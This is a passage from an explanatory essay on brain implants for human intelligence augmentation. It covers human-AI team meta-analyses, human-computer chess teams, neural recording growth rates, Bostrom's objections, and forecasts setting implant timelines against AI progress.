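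### What single cases can establish

As in the implant trials, single cases can show what is possible but not what is typical. S.F.'s case shows that a large gain in memory for one kind of material does not always spread to others. The people LePort and colleagues tested show that someone can have an exceptional memory of their own life and an ordinary digit span.

The cases also don't show whether a different kind of memory would help more. A mathematician would gain little from remembering every lunch since 1995, but she might benefit greatly from perfect recall of every theorem she had read. S. may have reasoned poorly in some ways because his images distracted him. An implanted memory that supplied information only when its owner consulted it need not cause that distraction, but it would resemble a notebook or a search engine, which people can already use.

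### Extrapolating to much faster minds

The changes in these studies are far smaller than the thousand-fold increases in speed or memory that writers on digital minds discuss. Nicotine shortens reaction times slightly, and people's natural speeds differ modestly. In Schubert and colleagues' test with two squares, someone one standard deviation faster than average responded in 325 milliseconds instead of 383. S.F.'s memory span rose about elevenfold, but only for digits.

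Extending the correlations that far gives meaningless answers. Suppose Sheppard and Vernon's average correlation of −0.24 were entirely causal and followed a straight line. A thousand-fold speed-up would cut the reaction time in the two-square test from 383 milliseconds to about 0.4, a drop of 6.6 standard deviations, so IQ would rise by about 24 points. But if the straight line applied to speed (responses per second) instead of time, the same change would be about 6,600 standard deviations, and the rise in IQ about 24,000 points. Within the ordinary range of human speeds, the two lines are almost the same, so data from people cannot show which one to extend, or whether either continues beyond that range.

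## Linking a person to an AI: team experiments and forecasts

People can already work with machines that do some things far faster than they can. An implant would connect the person and the machine more directly. No experiment has tested whether a healthy person with an implant and an AI solves more problems than the AI does alone. The nearest evidence comes from people who worked with an AI through an ordinary screen.

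### How human-AI teams perform

Researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from synergy, where they do better than either alone. A calculator augments almost everyone at long division. The hope that a person joined to an AI would surpass any machine depends on synergy, because without it the AI would do better by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

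When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the results depended on people knowing when to take the advice.

A simple model shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, their mistakes are independent, and the person keeps any answer on which they agree. The team's accuracy is then

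T = hm + c [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

where c is how often the person picks the right answer when exactly one of the two has it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. The last two columns below come from the formula.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | c achieved | c needed to beat the better one |
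|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

People who knew about birds could tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, and they overruled good advice too often. If the AI's accuracy on birds rose to 97 per cent and the person's stayed at 81, the person would have to choose the right answer in 88 per cent of their disagreements just to match the AI alone. Perfect judgement would add only 2.4 percentage points. These figures assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, people and AI often rely on the same literature and data. An implant might deliver the AI's answer sooner, but that alone would not make the person better at judging whether it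 is right.

Teams did better on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, than on decisions. On creative tasks they beat the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.19. This gain was not statistically significant, but it differed significantly from the loss of 0.27 on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts.

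Most of the AI systems in those experiments did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some errors probably remain. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes months, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026.

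Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found positive synergy in studies where the AI explained its advice and people then learned whether the advice was right, but negative synergy in studies with explanations and no feedback. This fits the model, since people can learn when to trust an adviser only if they find out how the advice turned out.

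Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions of human-AI teams in which software played the human members. Adding members could lower performance unless the team had a shared memory and clear rules about who approved what. Real people might coordinate better than simulated ones. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams of employees with AI did best. That experiment compared people with and without AI, so it shows augmentation but does not test for synergy.

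### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess shows how a team's advantage can change as the machine improves. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer during play. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

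In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. They were skilled at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply and at comparing the programs' recommendations. Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

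Programs of that period had weaknesses that a person could recognise, such as poor long-term planning in blocked positions, but later programs lost most of them. The best programs are now rated roughly 700 points or more above the best human players, which by the Elo formula gives the human an expected score below 2 per cent. A player that much weaker can rarely tell when the program is making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws. This makes it hard to measure whether the people still contribute anything, but their advantage is clearly far smaller than it was in 2005.

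Chess has complete rules and one definite goal, and both players see the whole board. In other work, a person may know things that the AI does not, such as what a client really wants, so the person's contribution may last much longer than it did in chess. The chess teams stayed ahead because of the amateurs' judgement about the programs, which they exercised with a keyboard and a screen.

### How fast the number of recorded neurons is growing

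Advocates of implants reply that a keyboard and screen are too narrow a link, and that future devices will reach far more neurons. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades. They calculated this by plotting the largest recordings from 56 studies on a logarithmic scale and fitting a straight line (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and laboratories now routinely exceed that in animals.

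If the count doubles every D years, growth from N₀ to N₁ takes

years = D × log₂(N₁ / N₀)

Going from 1,000 to a million takes log₂ 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings. How long that lasts depends on whose pace one uses.

| Basis for the pace | Doubling time | Years from 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 1950s to 2011 (Stevenson and Kording) | 7.4 years | 74 |
| Electrodes since 1990 (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*) | 5.2 years | 52 |
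| Electrodes, pace of 2021 on an accelerating curve (xcorr) | 3.6 years | 36 |
| Imaging with light (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*) | 1.6 years | 16 |
| Neuralink's plan of 2025 | About 8 months | 6–7 |

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extended the earlier lists of studies, using a language model to find papers. It predicts that electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace by 2035. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking, which would bring recordings of a million neurons by 2045. When Ian Stevenson redid that analysis with slightly different models, he got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years. Each analysis used the same recordings, so much of the difference comes from the choice of curve.

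Imaging has grown fastest. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the neurons through a microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) puts the largest such recordings at about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, compared with several thousand for electrodes. But the usual glowing proteins respond more slowly than spikes, and light scatters in brain tissue, a much bigger obstacle in human brains than in mouse brains. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as recording methods have multiplied, so a single trend line can mislead.

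Human implants have fewer electrodes than laboratory arrays. Neuralink showed arrays with up to 3,072 electrodes in 2019, according to Scientific American, but the N1 implant that its trial participants received has 1,024. In mid-2025 the company presented a plan to raise the number to 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. At that pace, it would reach a million in the early 2030s. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) repeats the 2026 target, but when the company announced its pivotal trial in November 2026, Silverman still described the system as the N1.

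The neuroscientist Sumner Norman, who later co-founded a rival company, argued in an online discussion that electrodes "struggle to scale quickly". He expected electrode devices suitable for people to have hundreds or thousands of channels over the following five years, or tens of thousands at best, with about one neuron per electrode. Going from 10,000 neurons to the roughly 100 billion in a human brain would take 23 doublings, or about 170 years at Stevenson and Kording's pace.

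### Why a thousand times more channels would not carry a thousand times more information

Musacchio notes that on a dense probe, several neighbouring electrodes pick up the same neuron, and each electrode picks up several neurons. Extra electrodes help to tell the neurons apart, but they do not each add a new one.

Neurons overlap as well, because many of them rise and fall together. Suppose a decoder averages the activity of N neurons to estimate one quantity, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of r. If each neuron's noise has variance σ², the variance of the average is

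σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second approaches σ²r. If r is 0.1, going from 1,000 neurons to a million reduces the typical error by less than half a per cent. A more sophisticated decoder can do better than a plain average, but it cannot recover information that the neurons do not contain.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimated the number of independent patterns in recordings from worms, fish and mice. This number grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.91. At that rate, a thousand times more neurons would yield between 32 and 540 times more independent patterns, which is still a large gain. The estimates may be too low because the animals' behaviour was limited during the recordings.

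Stevenson and Kording measured usefulness differently, by how well the activity of some neurons predicts the spikes of another. Musacchio explains that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded. If that continued, going from 1,000 neurons to a million would add only as much accuracy as going from one neuron to 1,000. It might add even less, because accuracy should level off once the recording includes most of the neurons that matter.

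A million channels would therefore help most if they covered parts of the brain that present implants do not reach. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, argue that researchers will also need new theories to interpret recordings on that scale. If the limit of about 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister measured lies in thought itself, even a perfect reading of the brain would not let a person communicate faster than that.

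### What advocates hope to build

Musk says he aims to reduce the danger from AI. The New York Sun's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Claims It Will Bring Brain Chips to the Masses* quotes him as wanting "a closer symbiosis between human intelligence and digital intelligence" and wanting to give people "superpowers".

Merge Labs, an American company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded with Norman and others, announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. On its hiring page, the company says its long-term mission is joining biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", with interfaces that use molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI is one of the investors, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

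In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, co-founder Alex Blania says that people will need a way to use very capable AI to imagine and understand more. He says a device that lets them do this matters as much as the AI because it makes the technology meaningful to them. The team experiments do not test this claim, since they measure performance on assigned tasks. A person could value understanding an AI's work even if the AI would have finished sooner alone.

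Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur, argues in his essay *bci/acc* that people need a way to compete with artificial superintelligence and that brain interfaces are the most practical one. He wants companies to start with non-invasive products that ordinary customers would buy, such as silent messaging, and use the sales to fund interfaces with increasing bandwidth. The plan assumes that more bandwidth will eventually add intelligence, which trials of existing devices have not shown.

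Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares brain interfaces with other ways of producing much more intelligent people. He considers linking one brain to another and linking a brain to extra neural tissue, among other options. He badly wants more intelligent people, but he finds genetic methods more promising than brain implants, even though anyone born using those methods would take decades to grow up.

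Some engineers are also looking at living tissue as a connector. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The cells would grow into the brain, electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals in. This might reach many neurons without pushing wires past them. A patent does not show that the idea works, and the idea is probably at least five years old, since two of the twelve inventors founded a different company in 2021.

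### Bostrom's objections and the replies

Bostrom's first objection in *Superintelligence* is that brain surgery is dangerous. He mentions infection, bleeding and electrodes that shift, and cites a study in which people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. These risks are harder to justify for a healthy person, who has no lost ability to regain.

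His second objection is that healthy people can already get most of the benefit without an implant, by using their eyes, ears, hands and voice. Suppose a lawyer spends 10 seconds dictating a question to an AI, waits 10 seconds, reads the answer for 60 and thinks about it for 120. An implant that sent the question instantly would shorten those 200 seconds by 5 per cent. Sending her the answer faster than she can read would save no time unless she could also understand it faster.

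Companies are trying to make brain implants less invasive. Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink's threads would soon pass through the dura without the surgeon having to remove it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Merge Labs wants to avoid putting anything solid into the brain tissue. Its founders told Core Memory that they plan to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain, while current electrodes reach only a few millimetres.

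Norman puts the resolution of ultrasound at about 100 microns. A cube of human cortex that size contains a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound alone would not pick out single cells. Existing ultrasound methods also mostly detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. Merge therefore wants neurons to carry proteins that make their activity detectable by ultrasound.

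Getting those proteins into neurons would probably require gene therapy, and Core Memory reports that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might also sit on the dura, which would require opening the skull. If the method works, it could avoid damage from electrodes, but it would carry the risks of permanently altering healthy brain cells. Blania says it "will probably take many years".

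A less invasive device would weaken Bostrom's first objection but not the second. The reply to the second depends on wider access to the brain. Norman argues that an interface with only one area is not enough, because the whole brain produces a person's experience. A device with wider access might transmit mental images that people struggle to put into words, but nobody knows how much of this content people have, or whether a brain could learn a code for abstract ideas sent into it.

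Bostrom's second objection is therefore the harder one to overcome. It would be much weaker if a person linked to an AI by a device solved unfamiliar problems that the same person could not solve using the same AI on a screen.

### Device trials and AI forecasts

Medical devices take years to develop. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant, and nearly three more to get permission for its pivotal trial. It had about a dozen participants in September 2025 and just over 30 in November 2026.

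AI has improved much faster, on the measures researchers have. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 per cent. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says this length doubles roughly every four months.

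If that pace held for the two years that each participant will spend in Neuralink's pivotal trial, task length would double six times, a 64-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of recordable neurons would grow by about 20 per cent at Stevenson and Kording's pace, or about ninefold on Neuralink's plan. Task length and neuron count measure different things, and a 64-fold increase in task length does not mean 64 times the intelligence. METR says its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

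METR's figures up to that point are measurements, but any statement about later years assumes that the trend will continue. Anthropic says that if the trend holds, AI could by 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Its co-founder Jack Clark went further in May 2026. According to The Decoder, he put the chance that an AI system will have built its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. Clark can see inside a leading laboratory, but his company benefits from high expectations.

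Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median answer was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Some of the gap with Clark comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires the AI to beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

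A useful link might need a million channels, though that number is a guess. Such an implant could exist in the early 2030s on Neuralink's plan, or in the 2070s if electrode counts keep growing at their pace since 1990. It would arrive before general AI only if Neuralink kept to its schedule and the slower AI forecasts were right. Otherwise, people would get the link after machines had overtaken them at most mental work. The team experiments and chess both suggest that a person adds least to the result at that stage.

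AI could also speed up progress on the devices. OpenAI expects it to accelerate Merge's work in neuroscience and bioengineering, and better decoders would extract more information from each electrode. But designing an implant faster wouldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for two years to see whether the implant stays safe.
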